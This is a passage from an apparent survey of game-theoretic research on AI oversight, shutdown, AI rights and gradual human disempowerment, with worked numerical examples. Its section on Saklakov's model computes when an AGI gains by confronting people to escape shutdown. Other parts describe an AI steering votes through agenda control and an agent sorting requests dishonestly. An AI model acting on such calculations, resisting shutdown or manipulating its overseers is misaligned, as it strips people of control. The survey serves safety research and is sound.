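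Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is an optimal policy if the system knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't, and that never deferring is an optimal policy if the person knows nothing relevant that the system doesn't. The proof assumes that both want the same result, that the person is rational, that asking her doesn't lower the payoff, and that they play only once. Full communication has the same effect as shared knowledge. If the system could tell her which code it had, asking every time would yield (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and it would have no reason to bypass her.

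Partly improving a person's information can increase her welfare but reduce her agency. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the system should always ask a person who sees only the first digit of her version number. Once she sees the whole number, the best policy is to run one of the two kinds of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.33, but she decides less often.

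### Asking and overseeing over time

People cannot watch every step an AI system takes. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the system chooses at each step whether to act on its own or ask the person, while the person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. She can correct an action or shut the system down only if it asks and she oversees. If it acts without asking, she cannot override it. This rule represents situations where intervention is too slow or too expensive.

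Their main theorem gives conditions under which a system that gains by acting instead of asking cannot make the person worse off. The game must be a potential game, meaning that when one player alone changes behaviour, that player's payoff changes by the same amount as a function common to both players. Suppose the system gains 2 by no longer asking at some step. The common function then rises by 2, and the person's payoff rises by at least 2 unless the part of it outside that function falls.

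The theorem rules out such a fall with a further condition, the ask-burden assumption, that she does not benefit from the questions themselves. If the questions keep her informed or in practice, and this is worth 3 to her, she loses 1 when the system gains 2. The assumption therefore leaves out one of the main reasons a person might want to stay involved.

Giving both players the same reward satisfies both conditions. If the players also receive private rewards of up to κ per step, the guarantee weakens, and the person may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. When γ is 0.99, private rewards of only 0.01 per step allow a loss of up to 4.

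A person and an AI system that share a reward still have to coordinate. In one of Overman and Bayati's simulations, an unsafe action lowers the shared reward by 50, and asking and overseeing lower it by 0.1 each. If an action has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe and oversight always prevents the harm, the shared payoffs for one step are as follows.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
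| System acts | −5 | −5.1 |
| System asks | −5.1 | −0.2 |

The AI asking and the person overseeing is an equilibrium, but so is the AI acting and the person trusting it, because a player who changes alone loses 0.1 and prevents nothing. Overman and Bayati prove that if some safe combination of policies exists, then in the safe combination where oversight reduces payoffs least, no player can gain by changing policy alone while keeping the combination safe. This does not guarantee that the players will find that combination.

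Their simulated players did find it. A robot crossing a grid with patches of lava entered the lava in about 15 per cent of cases early in training and in none after 2,500 rounds, while both players came to intervene at about 28 per cent of steps. The researchers also tested 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant used tools such as email and smart locks, but the person was again simulated, by a language model. The results show that two learning programs can coordinate on oversight, but not whether busy people would.

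*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two AI systems that each choose between acting and asking the same person. When the systems are unsure whether their interests conflict, one of them may become more willing to ask as the person becomes less rational. A system's readiness to ask is therefore poor evidence that its overseer is competent.

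### A question that works as a warning

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a person and an AI system that each have private information. In one example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf is sound, but the operator cannot read them. For an operator who minds damage, the grab is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. She puts the chance of a faulty bracket at 30 per cent, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot go ahead.

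Suppose the robot detects a fault. Asking her lowers the payoff by 100. If she treats the question as routine, she relies on her estimate of 30 per cent and approves, so the robot has no reason to ask, and the stack probably falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she infers the danger from the question and stops the grab.

The robot does not know whether its operator cares about damage. If the chance that she does is *b*, a question she understands as a warning saves 840*b* on average, so asking is worthwhile when *b* exceeds 100/840, or about 12 per cent. Tong proves that this threshold does not depend on how likely she thought a fault was. The result holds only if she and the robot both understand a question as a warning. Otherwise, she oversees only if she already thinks the chance of a fault is above 430/1,270, or about 34 per cent.

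Over repeated rounds she can learn from accidents, which in this example follow a faulty grab 90 per cent of the time. She can also learn that the robot's questions are reliable warnings. But if the robot also asks about more than 84 per cent of the sound shelves, the average value of the grabs it asks about is positive again, and she goes back to approving them.

### Systems with goals of their own

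In all these models, the system at least approximately shares the person's goals. If the action in the off-switch game were instead worth 10 to the system regardless of its value to her, and she allowed it 80 per cent of the time, the system would get 10 by acting and 8 on average by deferring. It would learn nothing about its own payoff from her decision, so uncertainty about what she wants would give it no reason to wait.

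In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models when an AGI would try to end human control. The AGI receives a reward of 1 in each period it runs and discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per period. If it cooperates, people shut it down with probability *p* per period, so its expected payoff is 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)). If it confronts them, it loses *C* and then runs forever, for a total payoff of γ/(1 − γ) − *C*.

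If γ is 0.99 and *p* is 1 per cent, cooperation is worth 50.25 to the system and confrontation is worth 99 − *C*, so the system confronts people if the cost *C* is below 48.75. If γ is 0.9 and *p* is 10 per cent, it confronts them if *C* is below about 3.7. A system that gives the next period half the weight of the present one (γ = 0.5) would not confront people even if *C* were zero and the chance of shutdown each period were 50 per cent.

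Saklakov then lets people respond. The payoffs are qualitative, with people's first.

| | System cooperates | System confronts |
|---|---|---|
| People trust | High, high | Very low, value of confrontation |
| People shut it down first | Moderate, 0 | Low, low |

If confrontation is worth less to the system than cooperation, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium. If confrontation is worth at least as much, no stable peaceful equilibrium exists, because people who foresee the danger will shut the system down first.

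Several of the model's assumptions favour conflict. One is that confrontation always succeeds. If failure left the system with nothing and the attempt cost 1, the far-sighted system would choose confrontation only if its chance of success were above about 52 per cent. Another is that the chance of shutdown is fixed, so the system cannot make itself safer by behaving well. If good behaviour reduced that chance from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the highest cost at which it would choose confrontation would fall from 48.75 to about 8.

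Saklakov concludes that systems with almost any goal would resist shutdown unless their design or outside institutions prevented it. This conclusion relies on a theorem about randomly drawn goals, whereas developers choose how to train their systems. Saklakov also concludes that an aligned system, by contrast, would never confront people, but this follows almost directly from the paper's definition of alignment as a prohibitive penalty for confrontation.

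### Legal rights and trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, accept that developers may fail to align AI and look for a change in the law that would make peace the better choice even then. In their basic game, people and an AI system each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. People attack by permanently shutting the system off or retraining it to have different goals. People's payoff is listed first, and the numbers are illustrative.

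| | AI attacks | AI keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People keep the peace | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

*AI Rights for Human Safety* models humans and AI systems as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. The two sides could then make many small trades, and each would lose future trades by attacking.

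Suppose trade is worth 150 a year to each side, and each year counts for 0.95 as much as the one before. The trade is then worth 150/(1 − 0.95) = 3,000 in total, which raises each side's payoff from mutual peace from 3,000 to 6,000. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings 5,000, so mutual peace is now an equilibrium. But attacking remains the best reply to an attack, which makes this an assurance game. With these numbers, each side keeps the peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so.

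An earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* predicts that a simpler right, not to be needlessly harmed, would have little effect. People would have to give up the advantage of attacking and would get nothing in return. Contracts, by contrast, benefit both sides, and small ones let each side test the other's good faith at little risk. This testing also partly addresses the worry that an AI system would not believe people's promises, although a legislature could still repeal the rights it grants.

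Trade keeps the peace only while each side has something the other wants. If AI systems came to need people less and their gain from trade fell from 150 to 50 a year, peace would be worth 4,000 to them and attacking would be worth 5,000. *Against Coercion* (2026) addresses this objection when it asks why a superintelligence would stay loyal once it had rights. Part of its reply is that rights would protect AI systems from one another as well as from people. In the example, protection worth more than 1,000 to the AI systems would restore the peace. The reply is weaker if AI systems could protect one another under their own rules that excluded people.

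Giving AI systems rights might also prevent people from shutting down a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that human rights conflict all the time, and that courts could balance an AI system's rights against public safety through due process. In Saklakov's model, a lower risk of arbitrary shutdown reduces an AI system's incentive to confront people, so fair procedures might make conflict less likely. But a hearing takes time, so people would still need the power to stop a system in an emergency and hold the hearing afterwards. *Against Coercion* proposes giving AI systems inalienable ownership of their own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and of the computing power they need to exist, which would be much harder to reconcile with an off switch.

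Under all these proposals, people would give up some control over AI systems in exchange for safety. If the public can no longer shut down or retrain these systems at will, it has less power to reverse its decision to build them, even if humans and AI systems remain at peace.

### Holding a veto and using it well

The warehouse operator has an off switch that the robot would obey. But she will still approve the dangerous grab if she doesn't know that the robot's question is a warning. A veto over a system's actions improves the outcome only if the person can tell which actions to stop.

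In the original example, a person who approves every request allows every action, good or harmful, so deferring to her yields 4, the same as when the system acts alone. If she approves the good actions and catches half the harmful ones, deferring yields 6. Usage records can show how close people come to approving everything.

Even a skilled overseer has limited attention. Suppose she catches every harmful action she reads about, but has time to read only one request in ten and approves the rest unread. If she picks requests at random, the average value per request is 8 − 0.9 × 4 = 4.4. If the system sorts requests by risk so that the tenth she reads contains half the harmful actions, the average rises to 8 − 0.5 × 4 = 6. But she then depends on the system to sort honestly, and an agent rewarded for each task it completes may have a reason not to.

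Better systems also need more accurate overseers. A system that is 98 per cent confident defers only to someone who is right at least 96 per cent of the time, and a person who has stopped practising may be less accurate than that. When many people stop practising at once, the effects extend beyond individual decisions.

These limits assume that she cares only about the result. If making the decision herself is worth 1 to her, and the system counts that in her payoff, the highest error rate at which it defers rises from 4 per cent to about 14 per cent. The system would then leave her some decisions that it could make better than she would.

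## Models of how individual delegation adds up to a loss of collective control

Delegating can be sensible for each member of a group and still leave the group with less power. Suppose the five members of a town's planning committee can each let an AI assistant read the papers and cast their vote. Every assistant votes as its owner would, given what the papers contain. Delegating saves a member effort worth 1. As long as at least three members read the papers themselves, the committee can notice a mistake in the papers and reverse its decision. If fewer than three do, it cannot, and every member loses 4.

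A member's own choice affects the committee's control only when exactly two others have delegated. If fewer have, she can delegate and save the effort without harming anyone. If three or four have, the committee has lost control whatever she does, so she may as well delegate too. In equilibrium, either exactly two members delegate and the committee keeps control, or all five delegate, the committee loses control, and each member ends up with 1 − 4 = −3. The second equilibrium can occur without any member making a mistake or any assistant disobeying.

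### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something similar could happen to whole societies. They use "alignment" for institutions as well as AI systems, but their argument can do without the word:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these institutions responsive in two ways. They vote, strike and choose what to buy, and the institutions also depend on their work and thought.
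3. AI will replace much of that work and thought, because organisations that keep people in charge will lose to organisations that don't.
4. Both kinds of human influence will then weaken.
5. Institutions already reward some conduct that harms people, and AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively.
6. Failures will spread, since a company that grows rich by replacing workers can use its money to change policy and public opinion.
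7. People could therefore permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, without any coordinated bid for power by AI systems.

Competition matters most to the third premise. Suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms that have people review every important decision and grow by 3 per cent a year, and half from firms that don't and grow by 8 per cent. After 20 years the first group produces 28 per cent of the output, and after 50 years less than 9 per cent, although no firm has changed its policy. But if unreviewed mistakes slowed the second group's growth to 2 per cent, human review would spread instead. The argument holds only if human oversight is a net disadvantage in nearly every part of society, and it may not be one where mistakes are expensive or customers insist on dealing with a person.

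The second premise has some statistical support. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and labour's share of income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. People matter to the economy as both workers and customers, and most have money to spend because they work. No society has ever run without human labour, so it is hard to know how much institutions would neglect people they no longer needed.

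People might not feel this loss of control, because they could be getting richer as it happens. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous while their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. If people started with all of the economy's income, and their income grew by 2 per cent a year while the economy grew by 10 per cent, they would be 81 per cent richer after 30 years but would receive only about a tenth of total income. Relative disempowerment could become absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy.

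People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that disruption alone can destroy it. The flood of AI-written letters to a public consultation is an example, because officials can no longer learn what people think, even though no machine decides anything. The paper adds that control is always relative to a particular person or group, so a manager may gain control through the same system that takes it from her staff.

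*Gradual Disempowerment* is an informal argument. It identifies mechanisms that could reinforce one another, but it doesn't prove that they are strong enough to overcome laws, elections and public resistance.

### Could AI representatives protect people?

One objection is that obedient AI would help people resist a loss of collective control. If everyone had an AI representative loyal to them alone, the representatives could predict where society was heading and negotiate a different course. Delegation could also let the public make more decisions than it does now. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a future in which ballots could have hundreds of questions because AI would help voters decide.

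One of Kulveit's co-authors has replied that even perfectly loyal representatives might fail to solve important collective problems, but is unsure. In the co-author's view, the answer depends mainly on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes more intelligent at once. For example, several local governments in an arms race might each use a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might agree to disarm, but they might also race to make binding threats, or reject a power-sharing deal because they foresee that it would slowly weaken their side.

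Game theory supports part of the objection. In the planning committee, five representatives that could talk to one another would only have to agree which three members keep reading, and none of the three would then gain by breaking the agreement. Talking helps less in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player always gains by breaking an agreement. AI representatives might still keep one if they could prove to one another what they were going to do. The UK's AI Security Institute includes this possibility in its research agenda.

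However well a representative negotiates, it also has little to offer in return for a concession if the person it represents has no savings and can't do work that anybody needs. The objection is therefore most convincing if people acquire such representatives while they still have votes, property and jobs to bargain with.

### Measuring who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, to track the loss of collective control. The model starts from decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. The paper proposes measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal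 ones are, and who belongs to them.

In a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal coalition, and there are 10 ways to choose three from five. The table shows what happens to those 10 coalitions as AI systems take over seats.

| AI seats | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
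| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI seats, the three people can still settle anything by themselves if they all agree, but with three AI seats, the two remaining people cannot pass or block anything without an AI system's vote. The number of mixed coalitions is 9 in both cases, so an audit that counted only those would not detect this loss of control. Counting all-human coalitions would give an earlier warning, because their number drops from 10 to 4 with the first AI seat.

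Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency, and each affects the measures differently. In one of them, human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. If AI takes over routine business and the committee shrinks from five people to three, any two of the remaining members can decide. Every minimal coalition is still entirely human, so the change shows up only in the number and size of the coalitions.

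In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain votes of their own. If the town keeps its five human members and adds four AI members, the votes needed for a majority rise from three to five. Only 1 of the 126 minimal winning coalitions is entirely human. People still hold most of the seats, but all five must agree to win without AI support.

The third pathway, agenda control, can operate even when humans cast every vote. Suppose a majority of the committee prefers plan A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, and an AI system schedules the votes. If it puts B against C first, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A against C, the final winner is B, and if it starts with A against B, the final winner is C. The system can therefore choose the result without casting a vote. It can also leave a plan off the list, and the members may never know the plan existed. An audit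 would have to record what the system removed as well as how people voted.

Counting seats is also misleading if members don't decide independently. If two of five human members always accept an AI system's recommendation, only one minimal coalition consists entirely of people who decide for themselves, just as if AI systems held those two seats. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions AI systems handle.

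Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for critical infrastructure, military uses and democratic government. In the committee with three AI seats, requiring every majority to include a person would let the two people block any proposal by voting together, but they would still need an AI system's vote to pass one of their own.

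In the model's terminal state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition consists of one or more AI systems, people no longer decide anything. Whether people have lost control depends on who belongs to the coalition as well as on how many coalitions are left. Five people who decide only by unanimous vote also form a single minimal coalition, but each of them has a veto.

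Boudreaux gives three reasons why the loss of control might be permanent once the terminal state is reached: AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be expensive. These reasons are plausible, but they do not follow from counting coalitions. Gafni (2025) proves a related theorem, not about AI, for groups that can vote to replace their own voting rule. When members' preferences are independent and unbiased, dictatorship is the only rule that such a group can never replace. A dictator always gets their preferred outcome, and so has no reason to vote for a change. The theorem does not predict that groups will adopt dictatorship.

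The RAND model provides definitions and measures that can show when human control of a committee is shrinking, but it does not forecast how quickly committees will hand over their seats.

### The layoff trap

The incentives to delegate are easier to calculate in business. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that can replace workers with AI and know that workers are also customers. A firm that automates a job keeps all the savings in labour costs, but the worker's lost spending reduces sales for every firm in the industry, so its rivals bear part of the loss.

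Suppose a worker earns 30 and AI can do her job for 20, so automating it would save the firm 10. She spends half her wages on the industry's products and would find no other income, so the industry would lose 15 in sales. A monopolist would bear the full loss, so it keeps her. If two firms share the market equally, each loses only 7.5 in sales for every job that either firm automates. When each firm has one such job, their profits change as follows, with firm A's change listed first.

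| | B keeps its worker | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its worker | 0, 0 | −7.5, 2.5 |
| A automates | 2.5, −7.5 | −5, −5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm gains 2.5 by automating, whatever the other does, but if both automate, each loses 5. With ten firms, each would bear only 1.5 of the damage it caused and gain 8.5 by automating, so more competition strengthens the incentive to automate.

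In general, if automating a job saves *s* and destroys ℓ of demand, each of *N* equal firms automates when *s* is greater than ℓ/*N*, or equivalently when *N* is greater than ℓ/*s*, which is 1.5 in the example. The firms would jointly want to automate only if *s* were greater than ℓ.

Firms find some tasks harder to automate than others, so the model also includes an integration cost that rises with each further task. In the main numerical illustration, AI costs 30 per cent of a wage, workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of their pay elsewhere. With seven firms, the formulas imply that each automates 65 per cent of its jobs, although all seven would earn the most if each stopped at 35 per cent. Workers and owners are both worse off than they would be if the firms limited automation together. More productive AI increases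 the excess automation, because each firm expects to take customers from its rivals even though those rivals are making the same improvement.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six remedies for this problem. The middle column of the table shows each one applied to the two-firm example, with invented amounts where needed.

| Remedy | What changes for the two firms | Does it end the excess automation? |
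|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income that raises each firm's sales by 20 | Every payoff rises by 20, so automating still brings 2.5 more | No |
| Tax of 30% on profits | Automating still brings 1.75 more after tax | No |
| Voluntary agreement not to automate | Each firm gains 2.5 by breaking it | No |
| Retraining that recovers a fifth of lost wages | The loss from joint automation falls from 5 to 2 | Partly |
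| Shares in the firms for workers | Some of the profit goes back to people who spend it on the firms' products | Partly |
| Tax of 7.5 on each automated job | Automating alone now loses 5 | Yes |

The automation tax works because it charges each firm for the damage it does to the others, which is 7.5, or half of 15. A basic income and a profit tax change how much a firm earns but not whether it earns more by automating. In the model, everyone gets the same basic income. A payment only to displaced workers would count as replacing their lost wages and would help in the same way as retraining.

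The result that voluntary agreements fail assumes that firms play the game once and cannot observe how much their rivals automate. If the two firms could observe each other and played repeatedly, a firm that broke the agreement would gain 2.5 at first and then lose 5 in every later round. Restraint could therefore last if the chance of another round was above one third. It would be harder to sustain with many firms, or if a firm could not easily rehire workers it had dismissed.

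These results are theorems, and their relevance depends on whether displaced workers really do spend less. If those workers moved to better-paid jobs, automation would increase demand, and the same reasoning would show that firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that past technologies often raised wages eventually, but they cite evidence that displaced workers suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. They also report that US employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and blamed AI for roughly 55,000 of them. That share is about 5 per cent and relies on employers' own explanations, so it is weak evidence that firms are already in the trap.

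### Labour as a source of power

The layoff model measures losses in profits and wages. If AI became cheap enough, the model would show no excess layoffs, because firms would maximise their joint profit by replacing everyone. Society might still have lost an important means of influence apart from voting, because workers could no longer put pressure on employers and governments by withdrawing their labour.

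Suppose a worker's output is worth 50 to her employer and nobody else can do her job. She can ask for anything up to 50, because the employer would lose that much if she left. If an AI system can replace her for 20, she can ask for at most 20, so she has less bargaining power even if the employer never dismisses anyone. A tax of 7.5 on automated jobs, the remedy from the layoff model, would raise that limit to 27.5 and so also return some power to workers. This part of the argument holds wherever AI is a close substitute for a worker.

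It is harder to establish that workers who lose bargaining power also lose power as citizens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point to the early industrial revolution in Britain, when output per worker rose rapidly from 1790 to 1830 while real wages stagnated. They attribute the stagnation to the weak bargaining position of workers such as the hand-weavers whom power looms replaced. They also compare a future funded by AI to rentier states, which are funded by oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect a state funded by taxes on AI profits to have little reason to ensure its citizens are represented.

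The comparison with oil states is only partly convincing. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is doubtful for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments give citizens extensive benefits but little political power. These two countries fit a narrower claim, that a government which doesn't need its people's work may look after them without giving them a say in how it governs. Norway is a counterexample even to that claim, since it was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Institutions built beforehand may survive a change in how the state earns its money.

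AI could also weaken citizens' influence more than oil does. An oil state still needs people as soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders, and AI might take over those jobs too. Norway still taxes its people's work, so its experience doesn't show what happens when that revenue disappears. A better test would be to compare countries whose dependence on labour taxes changed for reasons unrelated to politics, such as a jump in the oil price, and check whether citizens' influence changed afterwards.

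Expert opinion can't settle the question either. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes 26 tabletop games, held between April 2025 and May 2026, in which former officials, business leaders and researchers responded to imagined crises caused by AGI. Players repeatedly worried about mass job losses, shrinking income-tax revenue and AI companies as powerful as governments. The games show that informed people find the danger credible, but the scenarios started from an economic crisis.

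Irwin and colleagues recommend researching a token tax, a surcharge on the units of text that AI models process. Unlike the tax in the layoff model, it would not discourage firms from replacing staff, because it would apply to final consumers and exempt business use. It could replace some of the revenue governments lose when people stop earning. But a government that collected enough from AI to do without income tax would need its workers less, which is the danger described in the rentier comparison.

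### Unchecked work and shared knowledge

People also depend on one another to keep errors out of the information they share. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) considers users who can either check an AI system's output or accept it unchecked. Accepting it saves effort, but if everyone does so, shared standards of accuracy decline.

Suppose ten analysts write briefings that all of them rely on. Checking an AI-written draft takes effort worth 2, and the errors in each unchecked draft harm every analyst by 0.5 on average. An analyst who skips the check saves 2 and loses only 0.5 from the errors in her own draft, so she gains 1.5 whatever her colleagues do. When all ten skip it, each saves 2 but loses 5. An employer could deter skipping with spot checks, but if it inspected only one draft in five, the penalty for an unchecked draft would have to exceed 7.5.

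Hila examines three ways individual habits become collective. People may each decide without communicating, they may copy those around them, or an institution may set a norm. Deciding without communicating can lead to what Hila calls sociotechnical lock-in, where unchecked delegation becomes so common that no individual has a reason to stop. Hila argues that better communication and institutional norms can prevent this by giving users obligations to one another.

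When people copy each other, small differences between them can change the result. Hila draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people join in an activity once enough others have. Suppose one of the ten analysts stops checking on her own initiative, the second stops once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten will stop. If the second analyst instead waited until two colleagues had stopped, only the first would stop. Two offices with almost identical staff could therefore end up with opposite habits, and an observer could wrongly attribute the difference to the quality of their AI systems.

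Hila's account of lock-in is less final than RAND's terminal state because it treats collective habits as stable only until conditions change. For example, a run of obvious errors could lead users to trust a system less and start checking again. The dilemma follows from the model's assumed payoffs, so applying it to real users requires evidence on how much effort they save and how much harm their unchecked work does to others.

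More accurate AI would ease the analysts' problem, since unchecked drafts would contain fewer errors, but it may worsen a related one. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, models decisions that require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of a person's own circumstances. In the model, people who learn for their own benefit also add to the shared knowledge. When AI answers their questions well, they have less reason to learn, and the shared knowledge shrinks.

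In another invented example, this happens without any errors. Suppose learning a subject takes a person effort worth 3, gives her a benefit worth 4, and adds 0.1 to the value of shared knowledge for each of 50 colleagues. She learns it and gains 1. Then an AI system gives her half of that benefit without the effort. Learning would now add only 2 for effort worth 3, so she stops and is better off by 1. If all her colleagues do the same, each person gains 1 from stopping but loses the 5 that the others' learning had provided, and ends up worse off by 4.

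According to *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), the Stone Center's summary of the research, people's welfare in the model is highest when AI is moderately accurate. Very accurate AI that acts on people's behalf leaves them worse off, because the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the better advice. There can also be a tipping point, because maintaining general knowledge requires continuous human learning.

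This gives people who are content with their AI systems a reason to keep practising some tasks without them. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could return decisions to people if necessary, which requires keeping enough staff with the expertise to make them. The planning committee could keep in practice by having three members, in rotation, read the papers for each meeting. Each member would then give up an average of 0.6 in saved effort per meeting, and all five would avoid the loss of 4.

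## Experiments on racing and regulation, with people and language models as players

The models described so far make assumptions about how players choose. For example, the two laboratories compare payoffs, and the analysts skip their checks to save effort. Real players may misjudge the odds, copy each other or hate to lose. To find out how real players choose, researchers have put paid volunteers, language models and AI professionals into simplified races and markets.

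### A race between pairs of people

Domingos and Han recruited people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. After every round, the players saw each other's choice, earnings, risk and position. Each round paid a player as follows.

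| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end, the player who was ahead won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who were level shared it. But a winner, unlike a player who finished behind, could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from each round. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had been unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

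Suppose players can only be always safe or always unsafe. The race lasts nine rounds on average, so a player can expect these totals.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Both unsafe |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Both safe, or both unsafe |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Both safe, or both unsafe |

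With a maximum risk of 10 per cent, playing unsafe is the dominant strategy, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, the race is an assurance game. It is an equilibrium for both players to play safe when the maximum risk is above about 52 per cent, and for both to play unsafe when it is below about 92 per cent.

Real players can also react to each other. Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. Always being safe is no longer an equilibrium in any of the three groups, because one unsafe move can win the prize. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a player who is unsafe once wins by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that player's chance of ruin is only 10 per cent, so the expected payoff is about 99 instead of 59. In the 90 per cent group,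 the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy each other.

### Two failed predictions and three later findings

Domingos and Han publicly registered their predictions before collecting any data, which prevents researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict how often they played unsafely.

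Neither prediction held. From the second round on, people in both groups played unsafely 56 per cent of the time. To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had asked each person to pick one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss for either 2 or 70. The choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play in the race.

After seeing how people behaved in the 60 and 90 per cent groups, the researchers added the 10 per cent group, in which people were unsafe 64 per cent of the time. In a simple comparison, this rate is significantly higher than in the other two groups. But the researchers recruited the 10 per cent group later, and 69 per cent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent group. The difference is no longer statistically significant in an analysis that adjusts for nationality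 and the pairing of players. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that a lower private risk makes people less careful.

The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers designed after the predictions had failed. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. It estimates how the odds of an unsafe choice varied with what had happened earlier in the race.

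The clearest pattern was that players who had just been safe were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their rival had just been unsafe. The odds were about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of 0.61, p = 0.002), enough to raise a 50 per cent chance of an unsafe choice to about 65 per cent. However, some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. When the researchers allowed for this in a second analysis, the coefficient fell to 0.28 and the p-value rose to 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

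The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step behind (a coefficient of −0.30 for each step ahead, p = 0.048). Without adjusting for the player's first move, the p-value rises to 0.11. The effect also seems to depend on both players having just been safe. When the player had just been unsafe, the estimates reverse, with more unsafe play by players who are ahead.

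In the full analysis, people who made unsafe choices in the first round had about 1.2 times the odds of making them later, but this result also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, because a rival's last move is a response to earlier play. A stronger test could pair people with a computer that follows a fixed script, or randomly give one player a head start. If rivals do influence each other, as the data suggest, each player's safety depends partly on the other's decisions, and an early promise of restraint could change how both play. The researchers suggest monitoring and credible commitments for this reason, but they did not test either.

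### Private ruin and shared disaster

In most race models, a disaster at one developer harms them all. In this experiment only a winner could be ruined, so a player could avoid the risk by finishing second. If the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the rival is always unsafe, a player who is safe in the first round and unsafe after that finishes half a step behind, faces no risk, and can expect 16.6 points from the rounds alone. A player who is unsafe from the start ties for the prize but can expect only 6.8 points.

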